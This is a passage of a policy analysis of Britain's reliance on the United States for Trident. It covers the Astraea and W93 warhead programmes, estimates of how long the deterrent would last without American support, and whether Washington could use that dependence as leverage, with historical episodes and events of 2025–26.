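### Dates, progress and cost

The American programme is well ahead. It has passed Milestone B, the Pentagon's approval to begin full development, and engineers are now completing the production design, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026). Vigil's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (2026) describes how Sandia flew a small research rocket to measure the vibration that W93 parts will face during re-entry. The first flight test of the W93 itself should follow about two years later, around 2028, according to Satam's *U.S.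 Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (2026). Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the explosive package, expects the warhead to be ready by 2034.

Astraea was still "in the concept phase" in December 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by Pollard (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*. Some design work had been done by then. 葉 (2026), in *英國逾30年首款核彈頭Astraea亮相 與美國W93/Mk7計畫同步*, a Taiwanese summary of trade press reports, dates a system design review to August 2025. British officials have estimated that it takes 17 years to finish a warhead after deciding to build it, which would mean 2037. *Extreme Circumstances*, a study by the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, puts completion in the late 2030s or early 2040s. If Britain takes longer, the Americans will already have fixed more of the shared design.

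The cost of Astraea is secret. In 2006 the government expected a new warhead to cost £2 billion to £3 billion, probably excluding the factories. By 2021 the BBC was reporting £10 billion over 15 years, including factories, and Malcolm Chalmers of RUSI had suggested £15 billion to £30 billion over the life of the project. The government has since allocated £15 billion to warheads in the current Parliament, but this also pays for maintaining Holbrook and rebuilding AWE. Research and development on Astraea should cost about £1 billion over the next decade, according to Defence Industry's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026).

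Even past spending is uncertain. *Extreme Circumstances* puts it at £214 million by the end of the 2020–21 financial year, while FAS's *Delays Deferment and Continuous at Sea Deterrence* gives an official figure of £127 million by March 2022, a year later. The two figures must cover different things. In June 2026 ministers wrote to a Lords committee about a new Commons committee to examine nuclear spending (Jarvis and Campbell (2026), *Letter to the Chair*). The new committee might eventually explain the difference.

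Britain may also struggle to build the warhead on time, whatever the Americans do. By 2020 AWE's new assembly plant, Mensa, was at least six years late and its cost had more than doubled. The ministry was still paying to finish it in 2025. AWE now plans to rebuild and expand Aldermaston, and the ministry has bought 139 acres next door, according to CND's *Billions to be spent on Britain's nuclear bomb factory* (2026).

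### Whose choices?

Norman Dombey thinks Britain is replacing an adequate warhead because the US Navy wants a new one. He points out that the current warhead, Holbrook, has a yield of up to 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and that nobody has explained why this is no longer enough. In his view, Aldermaston has built to American designs since 1958, a practice he traces to the first meeting of the two countries' weapon scientists that year. The minutes, which the United States seems to have declassified by mistake, show that the Americans described the size, weight, shape and yield of several weapons.

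He is right that the timing of Astraea and many of its features follow American decisions. But official accounts contradict his claim that Britain has an agreement to buy the W93. Britain plans to buy the Mk7 aeroshell and some parts, and to put its own explosive package inside.

Dombey also says that nobody in Britain had any part in choosing the W93's specifications. Harries thought Britain would probably have some say in them, but not the final say. An unnamed official told the BBC that the W93 was a "joint project, in design terms". If that official was right, Britain has had more influence than Dombey says, but its own warhead is also less distinctively British than ministers claim. But as Harries noted, the official may have meant only the shared aeroshell, which would be consistent with what both governments have said.

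The government points out that British scientists design the explosive package, British workers build it, and AWE judges whether it is safe and reliable. These facts matter if American support ends, because a country that can make the package has already solved the hardest part of making a warhead. I think Dombey's facts matter more for judging who sets the timetable and what the weapon can do. But nobody could support his claim that there are "no good reasons" for a new warhead without access to secret data on how Holbrook is ageing.

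### What Britain gives in return

The ministry says nuclear cooperation benefits both countries, but its 2025 report to Parliament does not name a specific British contribution. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for 6.7 kilograms of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. In 1962 it let the Americans carry out about two dozen nuclear tests around Christmas Island, then a British possession in the Pacific. Britain in turn used the American test site in Nevada for 24 underground tests, the last in 1991.

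Since then the two countries have studied warheads without nuclear explosions. They held joint experiments in Nevada in 2002 and 2006, using small amounts of plutonium that could not sustain a chain reaction. British scientists also carried out a hydrodynamic trial at Los Alamos in September 2025, according to the same Taiwanese summary. In these trials, scientists compress a mock-up of part of a warhead with conventional explosives and X-ray it. Britain can also run them at EPURE, a laboratory near Dijon that it shares with France, so it does not rely on the United States for all its experiments.

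Britain's most useful contribution today is probably to check American designers' work. Those designers can no longer test a warhead to find out whether they are wrong, and they may discuss one in detail with very few people outside their own laboratories. AWE's scientists have the necessary clearance and experience. Their review has some value, but the United States has more than one weapons laboratory and could manage without it, whereas AWE could not easily replace American aeroshells or gas transfer systems.

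## How long the force would last without American support

In an overt withdrawal, an American president would announce that the United States would no longer supply, service or support Trident, so Britain and Russia would both know from the first day. The submarine on patrol could still fire. Published estimates of how long Britain could keep the force going without that support range from months to more than a decade, partly because people mean different things by "last".

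### Three meanings of "last"

The easiest test to pass is whether Britain can launch anything at all. Britain would pass with one submarine and one working missile, even if the submarine spent most of the year docked at Faslane. A naval officer quoted in The Economist's *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026) had this test in mind when he said Britain can fire its missiles "completely independently" of America. He was describing a force in working order rather than estimating how long it would stay that way.

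Keeping one submarine always on patrol is much harder. The next boat has to sail before the last one returns, so Britain needs at least two submarines in good condition, each with missiles, warheads and a trained crew. One breakdown at the wrong moment could interrupt the patrols. Britain would still have nuclear weapons, but an enemy could hope to strike while every armed submarine was in port.

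The force also has to be reliable enough for an enemy to believe it would work. Marion Messmer of Chatham House told MPs and peers that long-term credibility has a lot to do with perception, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025). Her examples were the failed missile test of 2024 and the submarines returning from long patrols with visible damage. In her view, Britain cannot explain away its poor test record by pointing to successful American tests of missiles from the same pool.

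Dorman (2024), in *The second failed Trident test*, called it alarmist to conclude from the failure that Trident no longer worked, because HMS Vanguard had launched the missile safely and shown that she was ready to fire. This is a fair point about the submarine, but it would be harder to stay confident in the missiles after they had gone several years without an American overhaul.

### The published estimates

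The most pessimistic estimate comes from the Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry into British nuclear policy that reported in July 2014. It said that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the British capability would probably have a life expectancy "measured in months rather than years". It pointed to the many American components in the guidance system and re-entry vehicle, as well as to the missile itself. That explains why the force would decline, but not why it would take only months. (BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* summarises a Guardian article on the report as giving the force "months at best", which leaves out the commission's "probably".)

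The commission's members knew the subject well and included two former defence secretaries and a former head of the armed forces, according to BASIC's *The Trident Commission*. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because they recommended replacing Trident and agreed with an expert who saw no reason to worry about the American connection. But they had no classified briefings, as Medact's *Comments on the Trident Commission* points out, so they could not check their estimate against Britain's stocks of parts.

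Plesch gives a more precise figure of eighteen months. A former official who had worked on buying Trident told him that the Royal Navy expected the system to keep working for that long if American support ended. The navy made this assessment in the 1980s, before it had sent any Trident missiles to sea, so it must have been a forecast based on planned stocks and expected failure rates.

Plesch thought the true period was probably shorter by 2008, because American companies had taken on more of the programme. He noted that Lockheed Martin had a one-third share in the management of Aldermaston and that Halliburton owned 51% of the company that ran the Devonport dockyard. The British state has since taken back Aldermaston, and Babcock, a British company, owns the dockyard, so this reason for shortening the estimate no longer applies.

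Matthew Savill, director of military sciences at RUSI, told The Times in March 2025 that if the Americans cut off support, Britain would have "a load of Trident missiles" in reserve, but "at some point" it would need to make its own with somebody else. In the same quotation, reproduced in RUSI's *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025), he called the cost of replacement "excruciating". He gave no timescale, so "at some point" could mean three years or twelve. He also assumed that Britain could get at the missiles in reserve.

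UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence* gives the longest estimate, saying it would take "several years, perhaps a decade or more" before the loss of support genuinely compromised operational independence. The article attributes this to stockpiles, spare components, trained people and well-established maintenance in Britain, but gives no figures or source for any of them. The claim about maintenance is doubtful for the missile, which Britain sends to the US state of Georgia for overhaul. The article also uses the test that is easiest to meet, the ability to launch, and a decade is possible by that test.

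No minister has said how long the force would last without American support. In the International Agreements Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Lord Howell put it to Joe Pitt-Rashid, an official, that Britain could not have a working nuclear force without American parts. Pitt-Rashid replied that doing without them would "probably be more expensive" and in places more complex. Nobody asked him for an estimate. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy warned in 2026 that tension with Washington might make American support less reliable in the near future, but it gave no estimate either.

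These forecasters also differ over how much support would stop. The Trident Commission assumed a complete withdrawal, including spare parts, software and engineers as well as missile overhauls. A partial withdrawal would do much less damage. According to Plesch, the United States stopped the most important exchanges on warhead design in the early 1970s, after a Labour government said it wanted no new weapon. This dismayed scientists at Aldermaston, but the Polaris submarines kept patrolling because they still had their missiles and American spares.

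### What would fail first

No government has published the order in which the parts of the force would fail, but a rough order can be inferred from how often each part needs something from the United States.

Britain would lose American staff and information first, probably within days. American engineers in Britain would leave, Kings Bay would stop releasing missiles, and Britain would stop receiving test results and fault reports. None of this would stop a launch, but if the US Navy discovered a defect in the missile a month later, it might not tell Britain.

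The equipment aboard the submarines would probably fail next. Fire-control, navigation and launching gear all contain American parts, some of which will break. Lockheed Martin developed the Dreadnoughts' navigation subsystem in the United States, according to CND (2026), so the new boats would have the same problem.

How long the force lasted would depend on whichever essential part ran out first. Suppose a circuit board fails twice a year across the fleet and Britain has five spares. The spares would run out after two and a half years, and the next failure could keep a submarine in port. Engineers could take a board from a boat in refit, but then that boat could not return to service. Software does not wear out, but without American help Britain would struggle to correct errors or adapt the programs to replacement hardware. Britain keeps its stocks of spares secret, so the eighteen months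 in Plesch's account could be about right for this equipment or far too short.

The missiles would follow over several years as their overhauls came due.

It is harder to estimate how long the warheads would last. Two submarines carrying 40 warheads each need 80. If Britain had enough tritium for 225 warheads when supply stopped, and combined the remaining gas as it decayed, it would still have enough for 80 about eighteen years later. If it started with enough for only 120, it would be down to 80 in about seven years. The gas would therefore probably outlast most of the missiles, but the neutron initiators and the American containers that hold the gas might not. The parts Britain makes itself, such as the hulls and the nuclear explosive package, should last longest.

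### Counting the missiles

A simple model illustrates how the missile stock might shrink. If a missile lasts seven years after servicing, service dates are evenly spread, and Britain retires each missile when its seven years are up, a stock of *N* missiles would fall to *N* × (1 − *t*/7) after *t* years.

A stock of 48 missiles would lose about 6.9 a year and fall to 16, enough for two submarines with eight each, after about 4.7 years. If Britain physically held only 24 missiles when support stopped, it would lose about 3.4 a year, reaching 16 after about 2.3 years and 8 after about 4.7.

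Public sources allow slightly better inputs: seven to eight years between overhauls, and about 46 missiles left in Britain's share. The number Britain holds on a given day is secret, but Reaction reports that all of Britain's missiles except those deployed on submarines are in the shared pool in Georgia. Three submarines with eight missiles each would hold 24, or 16 if one had just handed in its missiles for servicing.

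| Missiles Britain can use when support stops | Years until 16 are left | Years until 8 are left |
|---|---|---|
| 46 (every missile it owns) | 4.6 to 5.2 | 5.8 to 6.6 |
| 24 (three submarines loaded) | 2.3 to 2.7 | 4.7 to 5.3 |
| 16 (two submarines loaded) | 0 | 3.5 to 4.0 |

The shorter time in each range assumes a seven-year interval and the longer one an eight-year interval.

Britain owns 46 missiles in every row. The rows differ only in where the missiles are when American support stops, but that changes how long the force would last by several years. Losing access to the 22 missiles in Georgia would halve the time until Britain could no longer fill two submarines. That time would be even shorter if support stopped while a submarine was at Kings Bay with empty tubes.

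With enough warning, Britain could bring more of its missiles home. A Vanguard has 16 tubes, so two submarines that sailed to Georgia empty could in principle carry all 22 back, and Coulport can store missiles. But the Americans would have to hand them over, so Britain would need to collect them before the quarrel became serious.

Assuming evenly spread service dates is a simplification, because a submarine collects its missiles in batches. If Britain had loaded three submarines at equal intervals over seven years, it would lose eight missiles at a time, after about 2.3, 4.7 and 7 years. If it had loaded all three in the same year, the whole stock would come due for service together, anywhere from a few months to nearly seven years after the break. A cautious planner who assumed the earliest date might therefore arrive at the Trident Commission's "months".

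Reaction also quotes Tobias Ellwood, a former chairman of the Commons Defence Committee, as saying that Donald Trump will have left office before the missiles need replacing. This was optimistic in March 2025, when Trump had almost four years left. On the seven-year assumption, if American support had ended that month, a stock of 24 missiles would have fallen to about 11 by January 2029. Ellwood's argument is stronger for a later cut-off. If support ended in December 2026, Britain would still have about 17 missiles when Trump left.

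### What the count leaves out

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that Britain would retire every missile on the date the navy wants it overhauled. A missile may well work for years after that date, and in an emergency a British government could decide to keep overdue missiles at sea and accept less confidence in them.

Lower missile reliability might weaken the force less than one would expect. Suppose the chance that a missile works falls from 90% to 60%, and that failures are independent. On average, about five of a submarine's eight missiles would then work, instead of about seven. The chance of at least four working would be 83%, and the chance of at least one working would be above 99.9%.

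But missiles of the same age may all have the same fault. If a seal perishes in every missile after nine years, carrying eight is no more reliable than carrying one. Britain would find such a fault hard to detect without its own overhaul plant. It could test-fire a missile, but a stock of 24 does not allow many tests, and the range Britain usually uses is American.

Britain could also put fewer missiles on each submarine. A Trident II D5 can carry eight warheads, so five missiles could carry the 40 warheads otherwise spread over eight. Two submarines would then need ten missiles instead of 16, and a stock of 24 would take 4.1 to 4.7 years to fall to that number, instead of 2.3 to 2.7 years. The heavier load would shorten the missiles' range, and each missile failure would lose eight warheads instead of five.

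Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that Britain always has submarines able to carry the missiles, but the Vanguards are old and their refits have overrun. Very long patrols would let two boats cover a whole year, at six months each, but they also add wear, and Messmer told the committee that the submarines need servicing more often after them. That work would take longer without American parts for the launching and fire-control gear. A withdrawal would probably delay the Dreadnoughts as well, so the Vanguards might have to stay in service even longer than planned.

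With three loaded submarines and a reasonable stock of spares, Britain could keep up continuous patrols for perhaps two to five years. A missing part or a submarine breakdown could end them within months. If Britain were willing to leave gaps between patrols and use missiles overdue for maintenance, it could probably keep some ability to launch for much longer, and the UK Defence Journal's figure of a decade becomes believable.

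### When an enemy would stop believing in it

The force's credibility might decline sooner than its hardware. After an overt withdrawal, everyone would know when American maintenance stopped. Russia could also use the serial numbers Washington gave it to estimate how many missiles Britain had, though it would not know their service dates or how many spares Britain had saved.

Britain has traditionally judged its deterrent by whether it could destroy Moscow, which has its own missile defences. As the number of working missiles fell, Britain would lose confidence in destroying Moscow before it lost the ability to destroy a less well-defended city. Whether the force still deterred Russia would then depend on what Russia hoped to gain. A Russian government might accept a 50% risk of losing St Petersburg if it believed its own survival was at stake, but it would be irrational to accept that risk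 for a small piece of Estonia.

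## Dependence as leverage: would Washington use it?

Britain would lose far more than the United States if American support for Trident ended, but that does not mean Washington can use Trident to make Britain do things. An electricity company has no say in how its customers vote, even though most households would suffer badly without it.

Leverage is the ability to change somebody's behaviour by threatening to withhold something. A supplier has it only if stopping supply would hurt the customer more than the supplier, the customer believes the threat, and the customer cannot adjust before the harm arrives.

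### Testing the conditions on Trident

Britain would clearly be hurt more than the United States if cooperation on Trident ended. America sent Britain 955 non-nuclear weapon parts between 2020 and 2023, according to a Nuclear Information Service count cited by The Economist. A British official told the magazine that Britain already had what it needed from the Americans for Astraea, its new warhead, and could proceed without them. But an insider said that the United States makes virtually all the non-fissile components, so Britain would still have to find somebody to build them.

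Whether Britain could adjust in time depends on how long the quarrel lasts. After an open break, it could probably keep up continuous patrols for two to five years, but a new missile would take much longer to develop. A threat to end American support would give a president little leverage if he wanted to use a British airfield next week, because it would not start to empty British submarines until 2029. He would have to rely on ministers already being worried about that date, which they might be, since they are ordering submarines that will serve into the second half of the century.

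Making the threat believable is harder, because carrying it out would damage the United States too. The threat would also be hard to use twice. Once a president had made it, Britain would have strong reason to start looking for an alternative to the Trident missile, and other buyers of American weapons would wonder whether they would be threatened too.

Even so, a doubtful threat can work if the possible loss is large enough. A government that cared only about expected costs would give way when

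*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that Washington carries out the threat, *L* is what Britain would then lose, and *C* is the cost of doing what Washington wants. Suppose *L* is £50 billion and *p* is 2%. The expected loss is £1 billion, so Britain should make any concession that costs it less than that and refuse anything dearer. (These numbers are illustrative. Ministers who think the deterrent guarantees national survival would put *L* much higher.) Washington should therefore find it easier to extract small favours than large ones.

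The calculation assumes that giving way once settles the matter, which the Adam Smith Institute's *British Grand Strategy and Hedging in Europe* argues is a poor assumption when the United States is making the threat. A state's great power makes its threats more credible, but it also leads the target to expect more demands later, and a concession is worth less if it brings only a short reprieve. Britain has a particular reason to worry about this, because it would need American missiles just as much after conceding as before.

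An administration could also threaten something much smaller than a cut-off, such as putting British spare parts at the back of the queue or holding back test results for six months. Washington would lose almost nothing by doing this, so British ministers would have more reason to believe the threat.

In 2024 Britain and the United States removed the expiry date from part of the Mutual Defence Agreement. Malcolm Chalmers of RUSI called this good news because no future administration could use renewal as leverage, according to RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024). He was right about renewal, but each government still judges its own transfers, so an American president could set a new deadline.

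Britain might also give way without hearing any threat, because its ministers know that the missiles are serviced in the United States. This would be almost impossible to detect from outside, since there would be no open dispute to observe. At least one prime minister did not give way. In the 1960s Harold Wilson refused to send troops to Vietnam while Britain was waiting for its first Polaris missiles. Lyndon Johnson badly wanted even a token British force, but he delivered the missiles anyway.

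### The McMahon Act of 1946

The United States has withheld nuclear help from Britain before, for very different reasons. The first time was in 1946, when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing nuclear weapon secrets with any other country. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the promise, and American officials had misfiled their copy of it.

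Congress wanted the United States alone to have the bomb, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made it more anxious. It asked Britain for nothing in return for the information, so the Act was not an attempt to coerce anyone. The ban on sharing weapon designs lasted twelve years. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. *British nuclear weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at £100 million.

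American politicians did coerce Britain over nuclear matters soon afterwards, but they used money to do it. In 1947 two senior Republican senators learned that Britain still had its wartime right to be asked before the United States used an atomic bomb, and a right to a share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. They wanted both dealt with before Congress voted on Marshall aid, the American programme to rebuild Europe. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right to be asked and let the Americans have the Congo's ore for two years. In exchange it got limited technical information, none of it about weapons.

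The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain in 1958. *The US has the power to switch off the UK’s nuclear subs* recounts that the Soviet launch of Sputnik brought the two countries back together. By then Britain had also tested its own hydrogen bomb. It could adjust to the McMahon Act because several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and already knew a good deal about building a bomb. Britain has no comparable group of engineers who have built a missile like the Trident II D5.

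### Skybolt in 1962

In 1960 Dwight Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain Skybolt, a ballistic missile that a bomber could launch from well outside Soviet air defences. Harold Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak, its own missile project, and let American Polaris submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. Two and a half years later Robert McNamara, John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, decided to cancel Skybolt because it was expensive, its tests kept failing, and the United States had better missiles.

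McNamara warned the British about Skybolt in early November 1962, and Kennedy offered Macmillan Polaris, a far better weapon, at Nassau just before Christmas. Britain had no plan for its future deterrent for the roughly six weeks in between, although its existing bombers could still attack the Soviet Union. In return for Polaris, Macmillan assigned the force to NATO, but Britain could use it independently when supreme national interests were at stake.

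Some American officials hoped that losing Skybolt would push Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. McNamara had publicly criticised small national nuclear forces that summer, and people in the State Department wanted to merge the British force into a NATO fleet with multinational crews. But Kennedy overruled them, partly because he did not want to bring down a friendly government. He later asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out how the dispute between two close allies had come about. Neustadt mostly blamed misunderstanding, because McNamara had expected the British to ask for Polaris while they expected him to offer it.

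Skybolt shows Britain's dependence but is a poor example of leverage, because Britain almost lost its future deterrent to an American budget decision. The House's 2020 cut to the W93 warhead followed the same pattern.

### Nixon, Heath and 1973

The 1973 quarrel is the only one of these cases in which an American official withheld something from Britain to change its policy. Edward Heath had just taken Britain into the European Community. In April Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, proposed a new declaration of Atlantic unity as part of his "Year of Europe". Heath wanted the Community's nine members to agree on a joint reply. Kissinger was furious that British officials, who had always talked to him privately, now told him to wait for the other eight.

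In August Kissinger ordered a halt to some intelligence sharing and held up talks on helping Britain improve its Polaris missiles. The two governments quarrelled again in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Heath stopped arms sales to both sides and was reluctant to let American reconnaissance aircraft use British bases, and intelligence sharing suffered again.

The public record is incomplete on exactly what stopped, but the interruptions seem to have lasted for days or weeks. Missiles and spare parts kept coming, and the Polaris submarines kept patrolling. Kissinger also gained very little from the interruptions. In February 1974, a few weeks before Heath lost office, Britain sided with the United States against France at an energy conference in Washington. But by then Arab oil producers had cut their output, and Britain had its own reasons for wanting a common policy among oil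 importers.

Kissinger chose forms of pressure he could quickly apply and lift. The financial pressure over Suez in 1956 had worked within days. Withholding missile maintenance would have taken years to have the same effect.

American leaders kept helping Britain buy missiles after 1973 because they valued a British nuclear role, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. The British still worried that American support might fail in a crisis. *Does Britain’s nuclear deterrent have a Trump-shaped problem* (2025) reports that in the 1980s Robert Armstrong, Margaret Thatcher's cabinet secretary, advised her on what would happen if a future American government cut Britain off, though he called that "inconceivable".

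### The alarm of early 2025

In the first week of March 2025, people in London began to think that Washington might use Britain's dependence as leverage. On 28 February Donald Trump had quarrelled with Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, in front of cameras in the Oval Office. Over the next few days the United States stopped sending Ukraine arms and then intelligence. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the cut-off to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both.

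This was a successful use of leverage, and it met all the conditions. Ukraine needed the intelligence every day and had no time to find another source. It knew the threat was serious because Trump had already carried it out. None of this applies straightforwardly to Trident, because Ukraine was fighting a war, while a British submarine could go several years without anything new from America. But the episode showed that this administration was willing to stop military help to a friendly country within days, in the middle of a war.

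European governments also started to worry about the F-35, an American fighter that Britain and many of its allies fly. A rumour spread that the United States had built in a "kill switch" that could disable the aircraft remotely, which the Pentagon denied. But the F-35 relies on American spare parts, software and data files that help it recognise enemy radars, so Washington could ground a customer's fleet over time by withholding them. With Trident, too, people confuse the ability to stop a weapon immediately with the ability to let it deteriorate by withholding support.

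Sir David Manning, ambassador to Washington from 2003 to 2007, gave the best-known British warning when he told a Lords committee on 5 March that it was hard to imagine how Britain would defend itself if Trump ended nuclear cooperation or left NATO. *UK plays down concerns Trump could undermine UK's nuclear deterrent* (Hughes, 2025) quotes him as saying that such scenarios had been "inconceivable" until six weeks earlier and were now "on the table". Manning called his example "very hypothetical" and did not predict that it would happen. Sir Malcolm Rifkind, a former defence secretary and foreign secretary, thought American reliability might come into question over the next few years and urged Britain and France to work more closely on nuclear weapons.

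Downing Street replied the next day. A spokesman restated the usual position on operational independence and called the United States a reliable ally. Manning had asked about the end of cooperation, so only the second point answered him. The spokesman's one reason for calling America reliable was the "considerable mutual benefit" of the existing arrangements.

Others overstated the danger. The title of an article from the same year by the academic Becky Alexis-Martin, *The US has the power to switch off the UK's nuclear subs*, suggests an immediate American veto, for which there is no good public evidence. The article's stronger point is that the two programmes have become so entangled that it is very hard for either country to leave.

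The alarm faded fairly quickly. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, observed in *Europe's Nuclear Deterrent* that the problem had looked much more challenging in early March, when the United States seemed about to abandon Ukraine altogether, than it did in early May. He warned against testing the British and French forces only against the direst scenarios, because any force will fail such a test. This is good advice about deterring Russia, but it is less helpful for judging the risk to Britain's missile supply, because Britain would need decades to replace the missile and would have to start before the dire scenario arrived.

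### Greenland, Iran and the search for a threat

The worry came back in January 2026, when Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, a Danish territory. Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, said an American attack on it would stop everything, including NATO. Trump openly tried to coerce Britain through trade, threatening it and seven other European countries with tariffs for opposing him, but he dropped the threat within a week.

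On 28 February the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Keir Starmer let the Americans make limited use of British bases but refused to join the attack. *What replaces the special relationship?* (McIlhagga, 2026) reports that a leaked Pentagon email suggested punishing Britain by reviewing American diplomatic support over the Falkland Islands, which Argentina claims. After the Strait of Hormuz closed, Trump told Britain to "get your own oil", and by September he was calling for a united Ireland.

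The quarrel revived the argument over Trident. The Observer reported that Whitehall was growing nervous about its dependence on American missiles, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI told The Observer that the United States could hypothetically end the agreement and stop supplying the missiles. Ben Judah, a former adviser at the Foreign Office, called America "profoundly erratic, unpredictable, and emotional" and wanted a new nuclear partnership with France. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, wrote in The Reset's *Nuclear powered sovereignty* that Britain could no longer assume the American guarantee and had to recalculate it every day.

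All of these people were describing what Washington might do. No American official appears to have publicly threatened Trident in 2025 or 2026, even while the two governments were trading insults over Iran. The administration was looking for ways to punish Britain, and the ones that became public involved tariffs, the Falklands and Ireland.

This is decent evidence that Washington would not readily use Trident as leverage in an ordinary quarrel, but weaker evidence that it would never do so. A private threat might leave no public trace, especially if Britain gave way. Washington also risked less by threatening Britain over tariffs and the Falklands, so a president might save Trident for a dispute that mattered more to him than the use of an airfield.

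Starmer did not join the war, and he let the Americans use the bases only for some purposes. This is also some evidence about unspoken leverage, since it suggests that dependence on American missiles does not make British prime ministers obedient. But nobody outside his government knows whether Trident affected his decision to allow that limited use.

### The committee's report and the government's answer

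The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy took its evidence before the Iran war began and published its report on 27 March 2026. It put Trident maintenance first on a list of ties with the United States that might have consequences for British security. The list also included intelligence, the F-35 and special forces. The committee cited Trump's remarks about the Chagos Islands, which Britain had decided to transfer to Mauritius, and his use of tariffs against allies as signs that these ties might become less reliable.

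The committee's witnesses disagreed about what to do. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, said the two countries still had very similar interests. Michael Clarke, the defence academic, thought Britain must hold on to the relationship even as it changed. Nick Witney of the European Council on Foreign Relations had argued in February that Britain should reduce its dependence. The minister responsible, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, rejected the idea of "de-risking" the relationship, saying there was "nothing wrong with the US having a view of its own interests".

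He was right that there is nothing wrong with it, but that does not help his case, because Britain's supply depends on the Americans' view.

The committee sided with those who wanted change. It said Britain should prepare for a worst case in Europe and plan to move away from a relationship "so dependent" on the United States for nuclear and intelligence operations and conventional defence. It also wanted ministers to keep telling Washington how the United States benefits from the arrangement. These two recommendations are slightly in tension, because an ally that is visibly preparing to leave will find it harder to argue that it is valuable. But it is prudent to look for alternatives while staying on good terms with Washington.

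The government's response reached the committee on 1 June and was published on 24 June. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy records that the response said the emphasis should be on "interdependence and not overdependence", a phrase from Starmer's speech at the Munich Security Conference. The response called the United States Britain's most important defence and security ally and promised to reduce dependence on any single state. It listed treaties with France and Germany, new long-range missiles developed with European partners, and £500 million for a Sovereign AI Fund.

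Very little of this would keep a British Trident missile working. The government's answer on the American alliance mentions closer nuclear cooperation with France but not Trident, and it sets no target or date for reducing nuclear dependence. "Interdependence" overstates how much the two countries rely on each other, because Britain has no other source of missiles and the United States could manage without Britain as a customer.

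Elsewhere in the same response, ministers wrote that "dependencies are increasingly weaponised" around the world. They gave this as a reason for a flexible approach to sovereign capabilities, the things Britain should be able to do for itself. They refused to publish a list of these capabilities because it might reveal weaknesses to hostile states. That is a fair reason to keep some details secret, but Britain's dependence on the United States for Trident is already public knowledge.

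Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July and made John Healey his chancellor. Healey had put the 2024 amendment to the Mutual Defence Agreement before Parliament when he was defence secretary. Rogan (2026), in *Andy Burnham's top Cabinet pick is good news for the special relationship*, took his appointment as a sign that Burnham would spend more on defence and stay close to Washington. At the end of July the government confirmed the next round of funding for the Dreadnought submarines. UK Defence Journal's *US technology runs deep in Dreadnought programme* described both the British and the American submarine programmes as too far along to reverse.

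Wes Streeting, the new defence secretary, went to Washington in October to ask for a renewed partnership based on innovation and large-scale production, according to *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026). Later that month, Allison's *Britain told to plan for war without Trump's America* (2026) reported that a Leicester security academic wanted Britain to plan to fight alone and spend 5% of its national income on defence. The Liberal Democrats want to service the missiles in Britain and eventually build a British replacement. As of late 2026, the government still intends to keep Trident and the American connection while doing more with Europe.

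### What the United States would lose

Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes the best case that Washington would leave Trident alone, in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (Defense One, June 2026). She interviewed current and former officials in both countries. She accepts that Britain benefits more from the cooperation and relies on it more, but she thinks Americans overlook how much they get from it.

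Kwong puts Britain's total spending on buying, maintaining and extending the life of Trident at many billions of dollars, but this probably would not stop a president who wanted to make a threat. According to Oxford Research Group's *ORG Explains 6*, the United States covers most of the cost of developing the missile and recovers only a smaller share from Britain. The US Navy would have to develop and maintain the missile for its own submarines anyway.

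The American weapons laboratories would also lose their British reviewers, though they could manage without them. Kwong quotes John Foster, who once headed one of the laboratories, praising Britain's "clever ways to get the job done more efficiently". She adds that the 2024 amendment lets naval reactor technology flow both ways, so Britain may have more to offer in future.

Britain's role as a second centre of decision in NATO is worth more. Hoell (2026), in a paper for a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, explains that an enemy facing two nuclear-armed allies might deter one of them but not both. That role matters more to the United States as it shifts forces away from Europe, because a British deterrent can reassure some European allies when American promises no longer do.

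There are two difficulties. Russia may not believe that Britain would fire without American involvement or approval, as Kwong acknowledges, though she thinks Moscow takes the British force seriously regardless. Some Americans also do not want a second centre of decision. McNamara disliked small nuclear forces partly because an ally could start a nuclear war that the United States would then have to fight. A president who agreed with him might welcome a weaker British force.

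Kwong's strongest argument is that if the nuclear relationship broke down, Britain would probably limit or end its defence support, including American access to the bases at RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Both played important roles in the Iran war. Britain could also withhold intelligence. It runs an early-warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire that helps the United States track missiles, and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, works very closely with its American counterpart.

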